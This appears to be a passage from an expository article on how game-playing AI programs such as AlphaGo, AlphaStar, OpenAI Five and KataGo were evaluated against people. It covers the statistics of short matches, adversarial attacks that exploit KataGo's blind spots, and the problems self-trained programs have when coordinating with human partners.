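| Rating among the program's own versions | Progress during training | Weaknesses that all the versions share |
| Games against held-out strategies | How well the program handles plans it did not train against | Plans the designers did not think of |
| Private match with a professional | Its rough level before a public match | How it would do against stronger players |
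| Anonymous online games | Its strength against many people who are playing normally | Weaknesses a person could find by playing it repeatedly |
| Public match | Its strength against a top player under agreed conditions | Small differences in strength, because there are few games |
| Handicap games | How far apart two unequal players are | How often the weaker player would win an even game |

### Ratings among copies

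When a program is rated only on games against copies of itself, the rating can hide a weakness that all the copies share. For example, they may have no defense against flying units because none of them builds flying units. If ten new versions in a row each win 64% of their games against the previous one, the rating rises by 1,000 points, which predicts that the last version would score 99.7% against the first. A person who builds a fleet of Void Rays, which are flying units in StarCraft II, might still beat that last version easily.

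Designers can tie the ratings to something outside the pool by adding other opponents. For AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues included the game's built-in opponents and set the Elite opponent's rating to 0. But games against such a weak opponent are of little use for comparing the strongest programs. By the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points above Elite should score 99% against it and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a hundred games.

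Held-out strategies are a better check on shared weaknesses. To create AlphaStar's 17 held-out opponents, the researchers picked interesting plans by hand and trained programs to follow them, without using exploiters. They then ran 160 games against each opponent and counted how many opponents the main agents beat more than half the time. But these opponents had learned from the same human replays as the main agents, so they may have had some of the same habits.

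### AlphaGo's matches and the statistics of a clean sweep

Before AlphaGo, Go programs needed a head start against the best players. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten professionals of the top rank, 9 dan, but only with four or five extra stones on the board at the start. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result private until it published its research the following January.

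The 5–0 score covers only the formal games, in which each player had an hour before a countdown of 30 seconds per move began. Silver, Huang and colleagues also reported five informal games with only the countdown. Fan won two of those, making the full score 8–2 to AlphaGo. The formal games were closer to tournament conditions, but Fan's informal wins show that AlphaGo was beatable at the time.

Even a 5–0 result leaves a lot of room for luck. If a program wins each game with probability p, and the games are independent, its chance of winning n games in a row is

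p^n

By a common convention, a result is compatible with any true win rate that would produce a score at least this good 5% of the time or more. The lowest such win rate for a clean sweep is therefore

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Lowest compatible win rate |
|---|---|
| 3–0 | 37% |
| 5–0 | 55% |
| 10–0 | 74% |
| 60–0 | 95% |

A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 35 Elo points. If Fan's informal games are included, the lowest win rate compatible with the results drops to 49%, so AlphaGo might have been no stronger than he was. Both figures are lower limits, so the actual rate was probably higher.

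The public match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was also too short to measure AlphaGo's strength precisely. AlphaGo won 4–1, which is compatible with a win rate as low as 34%. Much stronger evidence came from the 60 online games that AlphaGo Master won around New Year 2017. It played under anonymous account names on Asian Go servers, and DeepMind revealed its identity only at the end. Its opponents included Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

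The online games were fast, however, usually less than a minute per move, which probably hurt the professionals more than the program. Ke Jie had far more time in the public match that followed in May 2017, which AlphaGo won 3–0. That match was a fairer test, but it had only three games, so the two results are more convincing together than either is alone.

### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind began testing AlphaStar against people in private. In December 2018 the program beat TLO 5–0. After another week of training it beat MaNa, a stronger Protoss player, by the same score. DeepMind showed the games to the public on January 24, 2019.

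The 10–0 total would imply a win rate of at least 74% if TLO and MaNa counted as one opponent. Each 5–0 result alone implies a minimum of only 55%, and TLO was not playing his usual race. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

The professionals also had little chance to learn from their losses. DeepMind drew its programs from the strongest mixture of strategies in the league and did not use the same program twice. If MaNa noticed a weakness in one game, his next opponent might not have it.

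MaNa won a later exhibition game against a prototype that had trained for only seven days and, unlike the December program, had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera version had a rating of more than 7,000 MMR, well above the company's estimates for both professionals. The program lost the only game either professional had played against a version with this more human view of the map, but one loss does not prove that the rating was wrong, since a stronger player can still lose a single game.

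### The dispute about fairness

After AlphaStar's December victories, people argued about whether it had won through better decisions or physical advantages. A human StarCraft II player sees only part of the map on the main screen and has to choose where to look, while the December version of AlphaStar received details of all visible units across the whole map at once. DeepMind replied that the program shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like professional players. But a person watching a battle can miss an attack on their base, whereas the program received information about both at the same time.

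Action speed was harder to compare. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But these counts include actions that achieve nothing, and TLO's was especially high because he used keys that rapidly repeat a command. Averages also don't show short bursts. A program could make 250 precise actions in a decisive ten-second fight and still have a lower average than MaNa over a ten-minute game. Five days after publishing its account, DeepMind added a clarification that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

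The complaint about AlphaStar's reaction time was weaker. The program took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed, while a person can react to a simple visual signal in about 250. The comparison is only rough, because a person in a real game also has to notice the signal and decide what to do about it.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because of better decisions, not speed or a wider view. Its main evidence about the view was that the version with a camera was rated almost as highly as the version without one. But those ratings came from an internal leaderboard, which mostly compared versions of AlphaStar with each other. A later test suggests that the view did matter. The policy trained only to copy people won 96% of its games against the Elite opponent without the camera and 87% with it.

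Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for real-time games between people and computers. For the next test, they worked out new conditions with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft II.

| | December 2018 | Battle.net test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map | A movable camera, with less detail outside it |
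| Action speed | Looser limits | At most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals who knew what they were playing | Players chosen by the online service, who were not told |

AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 per minute. It could make all 22 in one second, but then it had to wait. In the online games, its average speed as the game measures it was between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, while its opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Its peak speed was also lower than theirs.

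AlphaStar could still respond late to unexpected events between observations. After each action, it set the time of its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds later. Computation and the network connection added about 110 milliseconds of delay.

TLO approved the new conditions. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that when he attacked in several places, it "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". He had played the earlier version, so he could compare the two, but he had also joined the project as an adviser and is a co-author of the paper.

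### The blind test on Battle.net

In 2019 AlphaStar played ranked games on Battle.net against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. They knew they might play the program, but not in which game. AlphaStar had no information about who they were. Battle.net chose the opponents and maps as it does for any other player.

Keeping the program anonymous was difficult. The researchers tested a partly trained version for 60 games with each race, but its identity became known after 50, and they stopped the test while its rating was still rising. They spread the final version's 90 games, 30 with each race, over several accounts.

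With the games split up this way, the researchers couldn't simply read the rating off one account. They used Blizzard's formula for the chance that a player rated r beats an opponent rated s:

chance of winning = Φ((r − s) / 568)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A player 100 points ahead should win 57% of the time, and one 568 points ahead should win 84% of the time. The researchers then chose the rating r that made AlphaStar's actual wins and losses most likely. As a check, they applied the same method to TLO's latest 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, while the service reported 6,336.

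AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 MMR with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each rating is based on only 30 games and, by a rough calculation, could be off by about 250 points either way. The program may therefore have been about equally strong with Protoss and Terran.

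These results were impressive but do not show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals. TLO's rating was slightly above the program's best, even though he had lost 5–0 to the December version while playing a race he did not normally use. The ratings were also well below the 7,000 that the earlier camera version had received on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, although the final program had trained for 44 days. By Blizzard's formula, a player rated 7,000 would beat one rated 6,275 about 90% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the stricter limits and the extra races and maps, but the internal ratings may also have been too high.

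Vinyals and colleagues say the test does not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Like DeepNash's opponents on Gravon, the players had no reason to probe for weaknesses and would probably not meet the program again. If one player in 500 used a plan that always beat it, there would be an 84% chance that nobody tried the plan in 90 games. If one of those players published the plan, anyone could use it to win every time.

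Repeated play against a known program tests this better. Pim Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos, which was a small test of this kind, and one leading Generals.io player faced the 2026 program 256 times on the public ladder.

### OpenAI Five's rising series of opponents

OpenAI tested its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, against stronger and stronger teams. In the spring of 2018, the program played the company's employees, then amateur and semi-professional teams. That August, it won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals. It lost the third after the audience chose an awkward set of heroes for it. Later that month at The International, the game's world championship, it lost to a professional team from Brazil and a team of Chinese veterans.

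Such a series lets designers find a program's flaws early and with little effort, because a program that loses to amateurs does not yet need to be tested against a world champion. But OpenAI Five kept training between the matches, and its designers changed the network and the rules of the contest along the way, so the results cannot be treated as the record of a single program playing under fixed rules.

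On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By the earlier formula, that result is consistent with a win rate as low as 22%. The match showed that the program could beat the best team in the world, but not that it usually would. OpenAI Five also had some of the advantages people had objected to in AlphaStar. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average and, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, did not have to use a camera view.

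Berner and colleagues recognized that one famous match could not show how the program would cope with unusual play. From April 18 to 21 they therefore let anyone play against it online. It faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them. This time chance hardly matters, since the lowest compatible win rate is 99.3%. (Vinyals and colleagues describe the figure as the share of online *players* that it beat, but it is a share of games.)

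These open games were also a better way to find weaknesses than AlphaStar's blind test. The teams knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could come back with a new idea. A winning plan that one team in 500 tried would have come up about 15 times in these games, but probably not at all in AlphaStar's test. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five a total of 42 times, so some won more than once. But the average team played only two or three games, and most were much weaker than OG. The 99.4% win rate therefore doesn't show how OpenAI Five would have done in a long series against professionals who had time to study it.

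### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

When one player wins nearly every even game, more even games show little about how much stronger that player is. A handicap can measure the gap. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. If two players win equally often with a two-stone handicap, the gap between them is worth about two stones.

Ten years after AlphaGo, top Go players need a handicap against AI. Lee Sedol, now retired, said in March 2026 that he had lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with the same handicap in a three-game match in Seoul. He lost the first game and won the other two.

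The two stones gave Shin an estimated 17-point lead at the start of each game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. He also had more time, with five hours per game followed by a countdown of 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate while he was thinking.

An unexpected early move by KataGo contributed to Shin's heavy defeat in the first game. For the second, on July 19, he planned his opening to protect his lead. He chose a long, well-known corner sequence that filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. In the middle of the game he thought for a while that he was going to lose, but the plan worked, and he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

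In the third game, on July 21, Shin again avoided complicated fights and won by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on reports by the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts his estimated chance of winning at the start at 99%. This estimate assumes that both sides play equally well from then on. Such a position was far less safe against KataGo, as Shin had found out in the first game.

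Shin's victory was still a surprise, since most experts had expected KataGo to win and it had an overwhelming record against professionals who received two stones. But three games are too few to show that two stones make the players equal. The result is compatible with Shin having anywhere from a 14% to a 98% chance of winning each game. It is even weaker evidence about a game without a handicap, in which he would have no lead to protect and would have to outplay KataGo to win.

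Some headlines left out the handicap and gave the impression of an even match, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026), although a photo caption in the second article mentions the two stones. PC Gamer also wrote that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on July 21, but he had already beaten it two days earlier. The Korean report on the earlier game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), says more accurately that he was the first to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he did it with two stones. In unofficial games, people had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by copying an attack that another program had discovered.

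## Weaknesses that self-play leaves behind

A rating averages a program's results over many opponents, while exploitability depends only on its results against the opponent that does best against it. A program can therefore be far stronger than any person and still lose almost every game to an opponent that exploits its weakness. The clearest example is KataGo, which easily beats top professionals in normal play. Researchers have trained programs that win most of their games against it, including some that amateurs can beat.

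### An early warning in 2016

AlphaGo showed signs of such a weakness in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. It was ahead until Lee wedged a stone into the center with move 78, and it answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's value function still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at move 79. The estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then made several poor moves and resigned.

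The way AlphaGo searched may explain the mistake. Lee's move, like AlphaGo's own move 37, had an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, so the search probably hadn't examined it in any depth.

One lost game doesn't prove that a weakness is repeatable, and AlphaGo won the fifth game, but DeepMind still took the error seriously. In interviews, David Silver has called such misjudgments "delusions" and described AlphaGo Zero's pure self-play as the team's answer to them. On this view, a program that keeps playing itself should discover and correct its own errors.

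### Why self-play should remove weaknesses

When a program plays a copy of itself in a two-player zero-sum game, the copy can win more often by exploiting any weakness in the program's policy. Once the copy finds a weakness, the program starts losing games, and training corrects the moves that lost them. This process can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player has a weakness to exploit.

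Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably reach such an equilibrium. They also expect self-play to find the weaknesses that are easy to discover.

The argument fails in practice because the opponent may never find the weakness. The proofs assume an exact best response, but a real program searches for improvements close to the way it already plays, and its opponent is a copy that misjudges the same positions.

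Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group of stones as safe. When such a group appears in self-play, the opponent is a copy of the same network, so it also rates the group as safe and doesn't try to capture it. The group survives to the end of the game, and the result seems to confirm the mistake. To correct it, the program would have to reach positions where the capture succeeds, which may take dozens of moves that both copies rate as pointless.

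Self-play can leave a program weak in positions that it almost never produces, even when the learning method could handle them. A famous example is Problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from the early 1700s. It contains a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture at once but shouldn't capture yet. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast conversation, KataGo's developer says that a program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" at this problem. Wu trained a version of KataGo that started every game from the problem position. About halfway through a week of training, it began to find good moves that he had not seen in any earlier analysis.

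### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random play and learned by AlphaZero's method, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker resembled an exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that KataGo did not learn from its losses.

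An attacker that plays at random would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started the attacker against an early version and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

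Training a new attacker against the patched program exposed a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

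The attacker won by this method even when KataGo searched very deeply. The results below are for KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last column counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and assumes that the players take each color equally often, so the equilibrium result is 0. With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet it is almost as exploitable as a player who always chooses rock in rock, paper, scissors. These figures are minimum estimates.

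More search helps, but the win rate in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Running 10 million simulations also takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Search can't fully make up for a bad value function, because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

The attacker is weak enough that amateurs beat it, and giving it more than 600 simulations per move did not improve its results. A single rating scale cannot account for this. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, so it should easily beat everyone KataGo can beat.

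This circle also fits poorly with the idea that games look like spinning tops, with few circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among the strongest players. The idea allows for some circles near the top, but this one runs from a superhuman program down to amateurs.

Finding the attack took a lot of computing, about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

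### A person learns the attack

Once the attacker had found the method, a person could learn it from game records. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent. Without this method, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo.

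Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would normally win no games against either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

People, who can adjust to a different opponent, have done better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 simulations per move, and other players have used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Separate teams are unlikely to have all introduced the same flaw by accident. They used similar networks and similar self-play training, so either could be the cause.

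Wang and colleagues also cite a project by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a copy of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 simulations per move.

### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

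In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested this defense on newer versions and compared it with two others. For each defense, they trained new attackers against the finished program, because a real opponent would also adapt.

| Defense | New attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
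| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

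The gift attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a situation where KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The rule makes that capture illegal, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule and received a list of the moves the rule forbade. The attacker needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

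The second defense was a longer contest of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new version. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its normal play from getting worse. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it used 256 simulations per move.

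Even so, the final version was vulnerable to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power. This attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations, so the training had helped. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of the time against a much deeper search. All the attackers in the series used rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. A person would find these differences minor, but KataGo's defenses against one kind of ring did not work well against others.

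For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to replace KataGo's convolutional network. The convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which might make it hard to recognize a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can directly relate any two points. With 32,768 simulations per move, the new network played at the level of top professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker when it used 65,536 simulations per move, and 2.5% to the original attacker when it used 512.

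Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness and that convolutional networks are not the cause. Playing only an opponent that reasons in the same way may lead a program to explore less. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Later evidence suggests that self-play only partly explains the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. It lost 70% of its games to the original ring attacker. The games started from positions that already contained a ring, so the attacker didn't have to lure the network into making one. The result suggests that the underlying problem is a shortage of examples, since rings are rare in both self-play and human games.

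### Where KataGo stands in 2026

Ju and colleagues also trained a network with both transformer and convolutional layers on the same human games. This cut the losses from 70% to 24%, but a network that loses about a quarter of its games to such a weak player is still far from secure. They did not retrain the attacker against the new network, and in Tseng and colleagues' tests, retraining the attacker broke defenses that had seemed to work.

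KataGo's developers keep correcting blind spots as people find them. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples people added by hand. But Wu calls the deeper problem "still unsolved", because ring positions vary in too many ways. The groups can have different numbers of empty neighboring points, some of them shared, and enclosed spaces of different sizes, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. If such positions varied in only eight ways, with three options for each, there would be 6,561 kinds, and KataGo would have to handle all of them because an attacker needs to find only one that works.

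In July 2026 KataGo released its first official transformer networks, and in late August its self-play began to switch to them. By November one of these was its strongest reliably rated network, according to KataGo's training website. The new networks might handle rings better, since Ju and colleagues had some success with transformer layers, but the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained gives reason to doubt this. The ratings don't show whether they do, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks, none of which is trying to build a ring. A convincing test would train a new attacker against the new networks and measure how much computing power it needs.

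Training for a higher win rate can make a program more fragile. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists specially trained versions, including a small network from September 2025 that seems to have been tuned for games against superhuman opponents. According to the page, this network may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions.

Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve the defenses. One is to train against many more attacks, since defending against any particular attack takes little computing power. Finding the attacks takes more, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much as the defense. The other is to replace plain self-play with a method such as PSRO or the one behind DeepNash, which might expose a program to ring attacks during training so that it learns to stop them. Whether this would work in Go is uncertain, since PSRO did not clearly reduce exploitability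 in Ding's Street Fighter II experiment.

### Whether people have the same problem

People have blind spots too, and Wu notes that ring-shaped groups also confuse human players at first. A Go group normally survives if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops back on itself, and two eyes that look false under this rule are real. A player who relies on the rule would wrongly conclude that the group can be captured.

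The test that KataGo failed was also harsher than anything a person faces. The attacker trained for thousands of processor-days against a fixed copy of the program, which could not learn from earlier games. No grandmaster can be tested this way, and one who was might turn out to have weaknesses just as bad. The evidence that people are less exploitable is therefore limited to the attacks researchers have found, which amateurs could resist.

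But unlike a frozen network, a person can learn during a contest. Wu says that a person can usually grasp the idea behind a ring after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. KataGo would keep losing 97.3% of its games to the attacker, but a person who needed three losses to understand the trick would then start winning. Pim Niemeijer had the same advantage over Ataraxos.

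KataGo improves only when its developers and volunteers notice a weakness, add suitable positions and train a new network. Until then, an opponent can repeat the same winning plan. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, which would give the program some of a human player's ability to adapt.

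## Partners, several sides and changed rules

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is the right target, though KataGo's ring problem shows how far real training can fall short of it. In games with partners or more than two sides, a program can reach an equilibrium exactly and still do badly with people.

### Why a partner is harder than an opponent

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games in which a program moves and a person replies. In the competitive game, the program assumes the person will make the best possible reply and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points. It gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the two share the reward, and the program chooses a move that should earn 8. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result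 in the game.

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because several conventions may work equally well. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each keeps to the left or to the right. They earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. A program starts by choosing left 55% of the time and trains with a copy of itself. Left earns 0.55 on average and right earns 0.45, so left becomes more likely. The update rule from the rock, paper, scissors example multiplies each probability by 1 plus the average reward. With this rule, left reaches 70% after five steps and 95% after ten.

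A second program happens to start out choosing left 45% of the time. Its training mirrors the first program's, and after ten steps it chooses right 95% of the time.

| Pair | Chance of passing safely |
|---|---|
| First program and its copy | 90% |
| Second program and its copy | 90% |
| First program and second program | 10% |

With more training, the first two figures approach 100% and the last approaches zero. "Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria, since neither walker can gain by switching alone. If the walkers have learned different equilibria, they collide every time. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mismatch wouldn't matter, because any equilibrium policy for one player gets the same result against any equilibrium policy for the other. More computing power wouldn't prevent the collisions, because nothing in the rules favors left or right.

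### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained separate programs for each of five kitchens. Some learned by self-play or within a group of other programs. Others learned to work with a policy that imitated people. The researchers had trained this policy on recorded games between human players, about 16 per kitchen.

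Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of program. The programs trained with the human imitator scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot. When its human partner filled the bottom pot instead, the program stood waiting for soup and never got any. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

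The advantage of human data was smaller with real people than with a simulated person, perhaps because people learned to work around their partner's habits. The imitator may have helped mainly because its erratic play exposed its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training one program on many kitchens to see whether variety could replace human data.

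*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) applies this idea by varying both the kitchens and the partners, which come from self-play. To test the approach, 73 people played with six programs in random order, using two of the original kitchens. The program trained with both kinds of variety coordinated better than those trained with the earlier methods.

### Hanabi and other-play

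Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Ataraxos's method also mastered. Players can't see their own cards and depend on a limited supply of hints about color or number, so a good team gives hints extra meanings. In one self-play program, a hint of a certain color meant "discard your first card", while in a separately trained program the same hint meant "play your second card".

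Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a remedy that needs no human data. During training, each copy of the program sees the game with its interchangeable parts relabeled at random. In Hanabi these are the five colors. What one copy sees as red may be blue to the other, so they can't agree on a secret meaning for red. The program tries to maximize

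other-play score = average reward when paired with a randomly relabeled copy of itself

Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because 1 is more than 0.9. Relabeling shuffles those nine, so a program that always pulls a particular one matches its relabeled copy one time in nine and scores 0.11 on average. Relabeling doesn't affect the tenth lever, because it is unique, so a program that pulls it scores 0.9. In the corridor, by contrast, left and right are interchangeable, and every policy has an other-play score of 0.5.

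Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi programs with each method and paired them up. They also tried adding a training task, predicting whether a card was safe to play or discard. A perfect score in Hanabi is 25.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
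| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column is nearly constant, so a designer who tested each program only with its own copies would not have noticed the problem.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. This self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting weights. A program that plays well with partners from other training runs can therefore still play poorly with people.

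Other-play also needs someone to list the game's interchangeable parts, and it prevents only conventions that depend on telling those parts apart. One program still learned to use a hint of *any* color to mean "play your fifth card".

### Policies written by language models

A different approach worked much better in a harder version of *Overcooked*. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a policy as code, test it in self-play and revise it. They told the models that the policy would have to work with partners developed independently. The table averages the published scores over six kitchens.

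| Source of the policy | Score with itself | Score with a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Policies written by different companies' models also worked together. Some took on complementary roles or settled on a convention during the game. The models probably hadn't memorized the kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six. They may have done well because they had learned from human writing what a sensible cook would do. If so, their policies still drew on human data, but from text instead of recorded games.

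Chirra and colleagues did not test these policies with people. They came closer to doing so in Hanabi, where they gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. The resulting code played better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but worse than the best self-play programs when paired with copies of itself. The researchers then trained a new program by self-play while also training it to favour the moves the code would make. The new program got the best results both with that bot and with bots trained on human games.

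### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Researchers had earlier used a similar pull, towards human play, in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven European powers compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack, or it can support another unit's attack, including one by a different player. Support works only if it exactly matches the attack, so allies need to expect the same plan. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player

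score = (own centers)² / (sum of every player's centers squared)

These scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally skilled players average 14.3% each. When one player gains, the others lose the same amount in total, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. "No-press" Diplomacy bans messages, so players have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, introduced DORA, a program that trained without human games. They first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules as the full game. Top players could practice against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games, but DORA still averaged 78% after a correction for luck. However, a program trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, which showed that DORA was not close to an equilibrium.

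In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. SearchBot was an earlier program based on human games.

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
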